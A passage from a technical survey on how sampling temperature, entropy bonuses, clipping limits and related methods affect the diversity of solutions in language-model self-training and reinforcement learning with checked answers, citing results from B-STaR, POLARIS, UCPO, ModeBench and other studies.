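The order is the same each time, although the Hindi figures are less certain because removing a punctuation mark from the word counts reversed the order of the first two. The turning points vary. With LoRA, GPT-2 gained diversity by all four measures at T = 1. No single temperature would therefore suit every model, and some methods instead adjust it during training.

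Truncation had a more consistent effect. Across ten combinations of model, language and training method, every run with top-p = 0.8 ended with lower entropy than every run without truncation, by all the Rényi measures tested. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.5 to 48 with truncation, and by a factor of at most 4.7 without it.

One of the ten models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, at first seemed to behave differently. With top-p = 0.8, it lost 59% of its distinct words, but its collision entropy rose. Its default settings included a penalty for repeating words, which had been active throughout. Without the penalty, it lost 86% of its distinct words and its collision entropy fell, as in the other models.

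High temperatures brought some models close to the uniform noise that the theory predicts. When a Chinese GPT-2 model was trained on its own text sampled at T = 1.5, Chinese characters fell from 84% to 0.05% of its output in nine rounds, and it wrote fragments of Latin-script words instead. Only 51 of its 50,257 tokens contain a whole Chinese character, so a model that picks tokens at random would hardly ever write one. At T = 2, Hindi script fell from 77% to 24% of the Hindi model's output, close to its 28% share of the vocabulary.

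There is little evidence from larger models. The largest model in Srivastava's loops has 1.5 billion parameters, and nearly all the text is literary. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Guo and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made the score for systematic language peak in round 2 instead of round 4, so sharpening sped up the change in these models too. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tested temperatures of 1 and 2 in a loop with a single model and found only a marginal overall improvement in perplexity.

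Perplexity is also a narrow test of quality, since it measures how well a model predicts particular human texts. Srivastava did not ask people to judge the writing. These loops had no answer checker, and a checker would remove many of the errors that a higher temperature causes. The best temperature for preserving different ways of solving a maths problem could therefore be higher than the best one for preserving GPT-2's English.

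## Adjusting temperature as training proceeds

The best sampling temperature can change during training. A weak model sampled at a high temperature writes few correct solutions, while a model that has trained for many rounds writes many correct solutions that look alike. Several groups therefore change the temperature during training, usually by raising it. Their loops all include an answer checker, which the GPT-2 loops lack.

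### How a correctness filter narrows solutions

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first tracked how output diversity narrowed in a self-training loop with an answer checker. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human solutions to MATH problems, then ran nine rounds of 500 training steps each. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1 and was then trained on those with the right final answer, continuing from the previous round's weights.

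Pass@1 rose by less and less, while the share of distinct equations among correct solutions fell steeply. Pass@32 rose at first, then dropped almost to its level after fine-tuning on human solutions alone.

Variety held up much better when a process reward model, which rates every step of a solution, also scored the samples. If s is the lowest step score, between −1 and 1, the reward is

r = c + s,

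where c is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loop kept solutions with a reward above a threshold τ, here zero.

Zeng and colleagues suspect that checking answers alone selects similar lines of reasoning, while using step scores favours good reasoning of any kind. Taken literally, their formula also loosens the filter. A right answer never has a reward below zero, so almost none are rejected on their step scores, while a wrong answer is accepted whenever its weakest step scores above zero. Some of the preserved variety may therefore come from sensible solutions that end in a wrong answer.

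In later runs with 64 samples per problem, adding step scores raised pass@32 on MATH from 57.2% to 62.6%, while pass@1 barely changed. The process reward model requires extra computation, because its roughly 270,000 training annotations came from completing sampled solutions eight times from every step.

### The balance score

B-STaR, the method that Zeng and colleagues built on this diagnosis, chooses a new temperature and threshold for every round. For one problem, let n be the number of solutions that pass the filter, n′ the number of those that are both correct and different from one another, and n* the number wanted. The balance score is

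b = min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n.

The first factor is low when there are too few good solutions, and the second is low when too many bad ones get through. In the maths runs, n* is 6, because each round trains on about 67,500 solutions to 11,500 problems.

Suppose a low temperature yields three different solutions to a problem, all correct, for a score of 3/6 × 1 = 0.5. A medium temperature yields eight, six of them correct, and scores 1 × 6/8 = 0.75. A high temperature yields twelve, again with six correct, and scores 1 × 6/12 = 0.5, so the medium temperature scores highest. The first factor stops rising at six correct solutions, which keeps easy problems from dominating the average. However, the score does not account for how much the solutions differ, so it measures the supply of usable training text better than the variety of methods.

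Before each round, the current model answers 600 training problems at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1. The loop then uses the pair of temperature and threshold with the highest average score. If the search draws 64 samples per problem, as the round itself does, eight temperatures require 307,200 generations, equivalent to 42% of the round's 736,000, although Zeng and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Trying more thresholds adds almost no computation, since they apply to the same samples.

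| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Average balance score | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in all the others. In a repeat with finer steps, the temperature fluctuated between 0.85 and 1.15 from the third round on, so only the low starting temperature is a reliable part of the pattern.

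### What B-STaR gained

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@32 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 36.6 | 88.5 | 17.0 | 60.8 |
| Correctness filter, T = 1 | 44.0 | 88.1 | 23.0 | 57.2 |
| With step scores, T = 1, τ = 0 | 46.8 | 91.4 | 23.2 | 62.6 |
| With step scores, T = 1.1, τ = −0.1 | 40.4 | not reported | 18.2 | not reported |
| B-STaR | 53.8 | 93.6 | 27.8 | 67.2 |

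The fourth row uses B-STaR's final settings from the first round onwards and does worse than the default. A grid of twenty other fixed settings also scored lower than B-STaR in pass@1. On MATH, adjusting only the temperature gave 25.0% and adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6%, so the full gain required adjusting both.

The benefit was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 29.2% on MATH with B-STaR and 28.2% with the best alternative loop, a difference of five problems on a test of 500. On programming tasks, where Zeng and colleagues used no process reward model, the schedule raised pass@32 from 45.8% to 49.3%. But the baseline used a fixed temperature of 0.4, and a higher one might have done as well.

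B-STaR's temperature schedule seems to have helped by supplying more correct solutions to learn from, including some to problems that the other loops rarely solved. It probably did not help by flattening the model's probabilities. Under the idealized rule for repeated sampling, the temperatures of successive rounds multiply. B-STaR's nine temperatures multiply to 0.47, which would turn a 60/40 split into 70/30, whereas nine rounds at a temperature of 1 would leave the split unchanged. Nine rounds at 1.1 multiply to 2.4 and would flatten the split to 54/46, yet that run had the worst pass@1 of the four loops. The rule ignores the filter, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

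### Temperature in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on checked answers, each round is only a few updates on one batch of problems. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same problem, so it gets no training signal when they are all equal. Eight attempts at a problem will all succeed 66% of the time if the model's success rate on it is 95%, and 17% of the time if the rate is 80%.

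*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) compared sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2 at two points in a very long training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Early on, training at 0.6 was unstable, and both the reward and the score on AIME, a high-school maths competition, fell. Training at 1.2 began with lower rewards but overtook it. Late in training, 1.2 again gave steadier progress, although conventional intuition favours a lower temperature once the model is already strong.

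The early result seems to contradict B-STaR's low starting temperature, but the two studies used different starting models and training methods. B-STaR began with Mistral-7B, which solved 17% of its test problems at the outset, so correct samples were scarce. NVIDIA's model had already learned to reason from a much stronger model. NVIDIA also trained with GRPO, which makes failed attempts less likely, while B-STaR can only discard them or, worse, train on them. NVIDIA's comparison covers two constant temperatures, so it does not test a schedule.

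### Schedules that rise

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a temperature schedule in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, using programming problems and Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters. Starting with a low temperature and then switching to a high one worked better than using a high temperature from the start. The highest temperature at which training stayed stable also rose as the model improved.

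The paper recommends changing the temperature in a few distinct stages, because even a brief continuous rise or fall could irreversibly alter output diversity. It presents its temperature results only as graphs. The 17.6% relative improvement it reports for the full method also reflects changes to how the method treats overlong answers, so the figure is weak evidence for the effect of temperature.

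Other evidence on gradual changes is mixed. In *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that raising the temperature linearly did about as well as raising it by 0.1 every 50 steps, while raising it by 0.05 every 25 steps did worse. They argue that the smaller increases came before the model had settled, but a linear rise never lets it settle either. Differences between runs could explain the result just as well.

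Developers also need a rule for how far to raise the temperature. In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues test several temperatures after each stage of training and choose one that restores the distinct 4-gram score of the model's attempts to its previous level. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 1.4 to 1.45 and then 1.5 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both the rising schedule and its higher starting point did better than the usual constant settings.

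The recipe for GLM-4.5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, limits the loss of accuracy instead. Once the average reward levels off, the developers switch to the highest temperature that lowers accuracy on held-out problems by no more than 1% (*GLM-4.5*, 2025). This limit guards against noise but does not test whether the extra variety is useful.

### Several temperatures at once

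Developers can sample the attempts at each problem at several temperatures instead of choosing one. Zhuang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH and found that single temperatures worked only below about 1.4. A mixture of temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 matched the fastest single temperature early in training and overtook it at step 95.

The mixture also tolerated extreme settings. With one temperature at 1.0 and the other four between 1.8 and 2.1, accuracy was 0.56, the same as when training at 1.0 alone. With those four between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy was 0.51. Attempts at such temperatures are mostly noise, and GRPO trains the model to avoid them as long as a few coherent attempts remain for comparison.

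For a second 1.5-billion-parameter model, mixing temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2 gave a pass@1 between those of the two fixed temperatures and a higher pass@128 than a fixed 1.2. This is the better evidence on functional diversity, though the gain was so small that Zhuang and colleagues smoothed the curve to show it.

*TGRL* (2026) describes a similar method that samples one group of attempts at 0.3 and another at a higher temperature. With a 4-billion-parameter model, training collapsed only when the two temperatures were too close. Temperatures from 1.0 to 1.6 worked for the hotter group, and the model learned fastest at 1.2. Hotter settings kept raising the reward late in training without a matching gain on validation problems, so training reward is a poor way to choose the temperature.

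Raising the temperature only at uncertain tokens gave less reassuring results. In Zhuang and colleagues' runs, it raised average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 18.0% to 23.5%, but pass@256 on the 2025 AIME fell from 51.7% to 40.5%. They attribute the fall to the model spreading its probability over more solution paths. That would normally raise pass@256, so the model may instead have concentrated on fewer paths for some problems.

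### Learned temperature policies

A temperature can also be learned from the reward. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents TAMPO, which keeps a probability for each of several candidate temperatures. After a batch, it calculates how likely each attempt would have been at each temperature. Temperatures that make successful attempts more likely gain probability, and those that make failures more likely lose it. A correct solution built from unlikely tokens therefore raises the temperature. The method needs no extra samples, but it lowers the temperature whenever the model's most predictable attempts are the ones that succeed.

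Dang and colleagues report that TAMPO beat fixed and preset temperatures on five maths benchmarks, but two other groups got better results with a fixed temperature of 1.2. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, measured a lower pass@1 with TAMPO on both Qwen3 models they tried. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalize the Temperature*, found that the same strategy also did worse on models whose outputs had already narrowed.

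Zhou and colleagues instead add a small network that decides at each token whether to change the temperature and, if so, sets a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Forcing the network to set a new value at every token made training so unstable that, on the larger model, it did worse than using one temperature for the whole answer. The average learned temperature rose early in training, fell, then rose again, whereas the hand-made schedules rise steadily.

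On Qwen3-4B-Base, their method averaged 40.9% in pass@1 and 73.5% in pass@8, compared with 39.6% and 68.2% for a fixed temperature of 1.2 and 38.8% and 69.2% for TAMPO. Most of the pass@8 lead over TAMPO comes from solving four more competition problems. Training the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model took 13% longer with their method than with ordinary GRPO.

### When the temperature is too high

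The highest safe temperature varies widely between models. An and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B answered AIME problems equally well at any temperature from 0.6 to 1.4, slightly worse up to 1.55, and very badly above that, as stray tokens began to appear in its output. They started training their other model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at half the temperature they used to start Qwen3-4B. Yet Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models stably on programming problems at 1.8.

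Answer length may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues capped answers at about 4,000 tokens in their temperature tests, while An and colleagues allowed tens of thousands. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the solution, 33% of 4,000-token answers go wrong, compared with 98% of 40,000-token answers. A temperature limit found on short answers may therefore be too high for long ones.

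Too low a temperature can also make training fail. In Li and colleagues' runs, diversity moved towards a similar final level at most temperatures. But when a run began below that level, as could happen at a temperature of 0.6, diversity kept falling and training failed.

### Does the model itself stay varied?

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's attempts more varied, but not necessarily the model itself. Li and colleagues found that runs trained at different temperatures converged in diversity, measured as the share of unique 4-grams across eight sampled attempts. If each run's attempts were sampled at its own training temperature, the higher-temperature runs must have ended with sharper underlying probabilities.

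Suppose training always leads to a 90/10 split between two tokens in the sampled text. A model sampled at a temperature of 0.8 needs an underlying split of 85/15 to produce it, but a model sampled at 1.8 needs 98/2. The second model's output would then be much less diverse when a user sampled it at a temperature of 1.

Other training runs also suggest that raising the temperature does not stop the model's underlying distribution from narrowing. Liu, Diao and colleagues found that a high temperature raised entropy at first but only delayed its collapse, so they also used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. In POLARIS, the temperature had to rise because the model's attempts at any fixed temperature had become more alike.

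Yang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They continued training Qwen3 models whose entropy had collapsed, using two methods. One sampled attempts at a temperature of 1.2. The other first trained the model to reproduce its own probabilities at 1.2, which put the extra variety into the weights, and then went back to ordinary sampling. They tested every model at a temperature of 1 with top-p at 0.7, so differences in scores reflect the models and not the sampler.

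| Continued training | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@8 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4 | 43.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 |
| Attempts sampled at 1.2 | 30.9 | 44.7 | 35.9 | 52.7 |
| Higher temperature trained into the model | 31.5 | 46.1 | 36.6 | 54.7 |

Sampling at a higher temperature improved the models, but only by about a point in pass@8. Changing the weights helped more, though three AIME problems account for almost all of its two-point advantage in the larger model. This method also needs careful timing, because the target is always a flatter version of the current model and the flattening compounds. Yang and colleagues stopped before entropy began to rise faster.

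The pass@8 gains of Zhou and colleagues are inconclusive because each method kept its own temperature strategy during testing. Their scores reflect both what the model learned and how the added network samples from it.

Raising the temperature after training did not restore lost solutions either, at least between 0.4 and 0.8. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of a Qwen3-4B model, trained with reinforcement learning, on 120 AIME problems. Pass@256 was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. A hybrid sampler reached 67.5% by drawing tokens from the original model wherever the two models agreed and taking the trained model's top choice elsewhere. Some of the missing solutions were therefore still within the original model's reach.

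## Entropy control in reinforcement learning with checked answers

A higher temperature makes sampled text more varied but leaves the training update unchanged. Developers can also change the update so that each step sharpens the model less. Most methods for doing this come from reinforcement learning on checked answers, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

RLVR is self-training with very short rounds. In the standard experiment in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the current model writes 16 answers to each of 64 problems, a checker marks them, and the developers update the model once. The main run lasted 2,700 steps, each a round of self-training on 1,024 answers.

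Developers usually track narrowing with token entropy, the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. These studies use natural logarithms, so a 95/5 split between two tokens has an entropy of about 0.2. Researchers call a rapid fall towards zero "entropy collapse".

### Why equal rewards lead to unequal shares

RLVR maximizes the total probability of correct answers,

J = Σ π(y), summed over all correct answers y,

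where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y. A model that always uses one correct method reaches the maximum of 1, and so does a model that divides its answers evenly among ten. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every such division is equally optimal. The division a model ends up with therefore depends on the samples it happens to draw and on the update rule.

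Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 20%, and gets the rest wrong. Ten attempts contain, on average, three correct answers by A, two by B and five wrong answers. GRPO subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so every correct answer has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one has −1. The advantage sets the direction and size of each answer's effect on the model, so three answers raise the weight of A and two raise the weight of B. If each correct answer multiplies its method's weight by e^0.1, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 1.66 after one update and to about 2.1 after three.

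A gains here although it is no more reliable than B. Training the model to imitate the five correct answers would leave the odds at 1.5 on average, because the pushes balance once the model's shares match those in the data. GRPO's pushes have no such balancing point. Lochab and colleagues show that the expected change in ln(π_A/π_B) per update is

η × A⁺ × K × (π_A − π_B),

where η is the step size, A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer and K the number of attempts. The wider the gap, the faster it grows.

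In a small simulation that started with three equally likely correct outputs, GRPO amplified whichever one came up most often at first until it dominated. A solution method that has become rare is also unlikely to recover, because it seldom appears in the samples.

### Entropy bonuses

The simplest remedy adds an entropy bonus to the loss that training minimizes:

L = L_GRPO − αH,

where H is the token entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. He and colleagues tried five fixed values of α on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.0001, entropy kept falling towards zero. At 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, it eventually rose sharply and the model's output broke down, sooner for the larger values. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, 0.005 had prevented collapse and given better test scores than 0.001. Even a change of maths dataset, with α fixed at 0.001, turned a steady fall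 in entropy into a steady rise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training runs, attributes this instability to a constant bonus working against a pressure that varies during training, so a bonus that is strong enough at one stage is too strong at another. *Scaling Up RL* calls fixed coefficients "notoriously brittle". In *DyJR* (2026), the one coefficient tested barely changed average accuracy, which was 29.7% with the bonus and 29.8% without it.

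The entropy bonus also covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context. If a model is certain of its next token, moving 1% of the probability to one alternative adds 0.06 to the entropy, while spreading that 1% over 150,000 tokens adds 0.18. The bonus therefore rewards spreading probability over mostly nonsensical tokens more than it rewards giving that probability to one plausible alternative.

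### Skywork's entropy target

He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that responds to the current entropy:

- The coefficient c starts at zero. It rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below 0.2 and falls by 0.005 after each step with entropy above 0.2.
- The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below 0.2, with α = c. Otherwise α = 0.

The first increment is as large as a fixed coefficient that ruined the model, but it does less damage because the entropy bonus switches off as soon as entropy exceeds the target.

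He and colleagues also tested which other settings affect entropy:

| Setting | Entropy | Test performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature of 0.6 | Very low at the start, or near zero within about 100 steps | Learning slowed, then stalled |
| Two or four updates per batch instead of one | Very low within a few steps | Stopped improving consistently |
| Batches of 16, 32 or 64 problems, one update each | Little difference | Better with larger batches |
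| Four updates per batch, entropy target of 0.2 | No collapse, but unstable | Better than without the target |

An entropy target did not fully compensate for a low temperature. In a comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model, the target held entropy near 0.2 at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, but the model still learned more slowly at 0.6.

Making several updates on one batch speeds up entropy collapse because the later updates use answers the model wrote before the earlier updates changed it. It also didn't save time. A thousand steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 hours with four, since writing the answers takes most of the time. He and colleagues therefore trained their final 7- and 32-billion-parameter models with one update per batch, and they advise against using the entropy target with many updates per batch.

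Training raised the average score on two years of AIME and a programming benchmark from 43.6% to 57.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 57.8% to 72.8% for the larger one. The entropy target may account for little of these gains. The 2,700-step run, which made one update per batch and had no entropy control, averaged 57.7%, about the same as the released 7-billion-parameter model. The two runs differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the target matters most when training reuses each batch.

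Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) also tried the method in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, setting the target to the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Entropy dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME ended higher than without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without ending at a lower entropy. But the target needs tuning, and *Scaling Up RL* warns that it adds another sensitive setting.

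He et al. measured accuracy and entropy, but not the variety of correct solutions. Their results show that preventing entropy collapse can help learning, but not that the model kept more solution methods.

### Which updates lower entropy

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive the effect of an update on the entropy at a single position in the text. Its direction depends on whether the answer was correct and how likely the token already was:

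| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Most sampled tokens are already likely, so rewarding correct answers tends to lower entropy and penalizing wrong ones tends to raise it. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct answers, but stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones. Jin and colleagues also found that tokens in correct answers cause most of the collapse. Rejection sampling usually trains on correct answers alone, which may be one reason self-training loops that use it lose diversity.

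### The two clipping limits

Clipping limits how far repeated updates on one batch can change a token's probability. Let r be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With advantage A, training maximizes

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A),

where the clip function keeps r between the two limits. Both ε values are usually 0.2. In a correct answer, the update stops raising a token once its probability has grown by 20%. In a wrong answer, it stops lowering a token once its probability has fallen by 20%.

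The upper limit mostly restricts how much rare tokens can gain in probability. *DAPO* (2025) gives the example of a token at 1%, which can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. DAPO, an open training system, therefore raises the upper limit by setting ε_high to 0.28. It leaves the lower limit unchanged because loosening that limit would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

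Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove the point made in their title, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. For a small step of a simplified update rule, the change in entropy is proportional to

E[As] + p × E[max(−A, 0) s | lower limit] − q × E[max(A, 0) s | upper limit].

Here s = −ln π − H, which is positive for tokens rarer than average at that position. E is an average over tokens drawn from the model, and p and q are the probabilities that a token has passed the lower and upper limits, respectively. The first term gives the effect of the rewards without clipping. If the clipped tokens are mostly rare, s is mostly positive for them, so the lower limit adds to entropy and the upper limit subtracts from it.

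The remaining step is to show that clipped tokens are rare. A token with a probability of 95% cannot grow by 20%, so only the other tokens can pass the upper limit. If an update raises that token to just over 96%, the combined share of the others falls from 5% to under 4%. This drop of more than 20% takes them past the lower limit, although the leading token's probability has barely changed.

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the proof applies only when the most likely token has almost 99% of the probability. In one training run by Park and colleagues, 63% of positions met a 99% threshold at the start and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof also assumes a much simpler model than a neural network, so they checked the result on a real network. In a single update of Qwen2.5-3B, the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0006 and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015.

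Clipping can therefore reduce a model's entropy even when rewards contain no information. Park and colleagues rewarded answers at random, which makes the first term zero on average. When both ε values were 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

With real rewards, removing the upper limit from the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised average pass@32 on four maths benchmarks from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit instead of the upper one reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%. Each result is the average of three runs, which varied by a few points.

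The best upper limit, ε_high, depends on the model and the data. In the Skywork setup with four updates per batch, raising ε_high to 0.25 or 0.265 slowed the entropy collapse and improved test scores. Raising it to 0.28, the value used in DAPO, made entropy rise sharply without improving scores. In Jin and colleagues' runs, 0.28 also raised entropy, but the rise stayed controlled.

### Limits on the tokens that drive entropy down

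Two other methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on a very small set of tokens. For a simplified update, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln π, A).

Entropy falls when log-probability and advantage have a positive covariance across tokens, meaning that the tokens that are already likely also tend to have higher advantages. Each token's contribution to the covariance is its log-probability minus the average log-probability, multiplied by its advantage minus the average advantage, and a few tokens have very large contributions.

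Clip-Cov removes some of these tokens from the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a version that removes 0.02% of the batch's tokens, chosen at random from those with contributions between 1 and 5. KL-Cov keeps the top 0.02% of tokens by contribution in the update but penalizes changes to their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) sets the penalty coefficient to 1. In a batch of ten million tokens, either method acts on about 2,000.

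The evidence on whether covariance predicts changes in entropy is mixed. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that covariance correctly indicated whether entropy rose or fell for 42 of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints, but they calculated it from the changes that had actually occurred in the model. Hao and colleagues tested the estimate available during training, which relies on advantages, and found almost no correlation with the true changes in entropy (0.05 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 0.39 for their own formula).

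Clip-Cov also failed outright in Yu and colleagues' run with Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy on 500 MATH problems dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Answers ran to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, most updates had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on, so the model did not recover.

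Hao and colleagues tested several methods of controlling entropy with clipping almost switched off. An entropy bonus raised entropy rapidly, and Clip-Cov did not keep it steady. A third method, which gives uncertain tokens larger advantages, did not prevent entropy from collapsing. Larger advantages magnify entropy changes in both directions, so this method can speed up a decline that has already begun.

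The paper's own method, STEER, estimates the entropy change at each token and reduces the weight of tokens with large changes to as little as 0.7. With STEER and normal clipping, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% on six maths benchmarks. It averaged 44.2% with GRPO, 44.5% with an entropy bonus, 44.7% with a higher upper clipping limit, 44.4% with KL-Cov and 45.7% with Clip-Cov. The established controls therefore improved accuracy over GRPO by 0.2 to 1.5 points in this comparison.

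### Does token entropy measure useful variety?

All these controls assume that a model with higher entropy has more useful alternatives. For whole answers, Yu and colleagues split entropy into three parts:

H = H(correct or wrong) + P(correct) × H(correct answers) + P(wrong) × H(wrong answers).

Suppose a model is right half the time, with two equally likely correct answers and eight equally likely wrong ones. Its entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 bits. If training raises accuracy to 90% and changes nothing else, entropy falls to 1.67 bits, although both correct answers survive. If accuracy stays at 50% but one correct answer disappears, entropy falls less, to 2.5 bits, even though only this change reduces the diversity of correct answers.

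Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with six RLVR methods each, and wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 cases. The difference persisted among answers to the same question, though it was not statistically clear in two cases. Raising average token entropy may therefore preserve variety mainly in wrong answers.

Entropy also did not predict how the methods ranked by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71.0% of the MATH problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO. However, GTPO had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes and kept the fewest solution strategies, so very low entropy can be a useful warning sign, even though higher entropy guarantees little.

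Other results also link entropy more closely to pass@k than to accuracy. Across 15 combinations of clipping limits, Park and colleagues found a strong association between entropy and pass@32 on grade-school maths, but no clear association between entropy and average accuracy. In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy correlated positively with pass@64 on all five maths benchmarks, but negatively on programming and instruction-following.

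Yu and colleagues also grouped correct solutions by strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies. Every trained model they could assess had a lower number than its starting model, keeping between 83.7% and 99.9% of it. Models that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, but this result is tentative because there was only one run per method and five or six models at each size.

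Solutions can vary more in wording while using fewer distinct approaches. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examined RLVR methods designed to preserve diversity, using problems that every model compared could solve at least 16 times. The number of distinct approaches fell under every method. One method, DIVER, maintained the variety of wording or equations that it rewarded but still lost approaches. In one analysis, 80.6% of a gain in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach.

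### Spreading probability over correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO) targets the division among correct answers directly. It maximizes

log Z − τ × KL(u‖q),

where Z is the total probability of correct answers, q is how the model divides that probability, and u is an even division. When τ is above zero, the only optimum is a model that is always correct and uses every correct answer equally often.

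UCPO redistributes the pushes among the correct attempts in each group without changing their total. Suppose a group has three correct attempts, and the model's probabilities for them are in the ratio 2:2:1. GRPO gives each a third of the total push. With τ = 0.5, UCPO gives the two likelier attempts 29% each and the least likely 42%. The extra computation is negligible.

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with several entropy controls. The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks. The first two models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

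| Training | 1.5B pass@1 | 1.5B pass@64 | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@64 | Qwen2.5-7B pass@1 | Qwen2.5-7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 | 74.8 | 47.4 | 79.7 | 34.1 | 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6 | 75.0 | 48.0 | 81.7 | 31.4 | 69.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 74.0 | 48.8 | 81.7 | 31.6 | 70.3 |
| Larger advantages for uncertain tokens | 40.1 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 72.4 |
| UCPO | 39.7 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 83.3 | 33.9 | 73.2 |

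UCPO improved pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO. Pass@1 fell by 2 points in the smallest model and hardly at all in the other two. UCPO's lead over the next-best method is sometimes tiny, given that one AIME problem changes these averages by 0.7 points.

The share of equations unique to one correct solution was 0.182 with GRPO, 0.215 with UCPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus, so the bonus made correct solutions less varied by this measure. However, solutions with different equations can still use the same strategy. UCPO also uses the probability of the whole text, so it can give extra weight to an unusual wording of the common method as well as to a rare method.

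### Counting solutions with ModeBench

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid having to judge whether two texts use the same method. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task, including graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and short Python programs. A checker reports both whether an answer is correct and which distinct solution, or mode, it represents. The measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers belong to different modes, so a rise in accuracy does not automatically raise it.

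Training Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks using three methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced diversity in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22, depending on the method.

Much stronger models also concentrate their answers on a few solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was correct every time, but it produced only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts found between one and four, so extra sampling recovers little of the missing variety.

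Re:Max stores one correct example of each mode the first time the model finds it. Later updates train on the stored examples with equal weight, so a mode found once gets as much training as one found a hundred times. A rare mode can therefore keep influencing training without being sampled again. Re:Max requires no extra sampling, but it adds a training update on up to 16 stored examples for each problem revisited.

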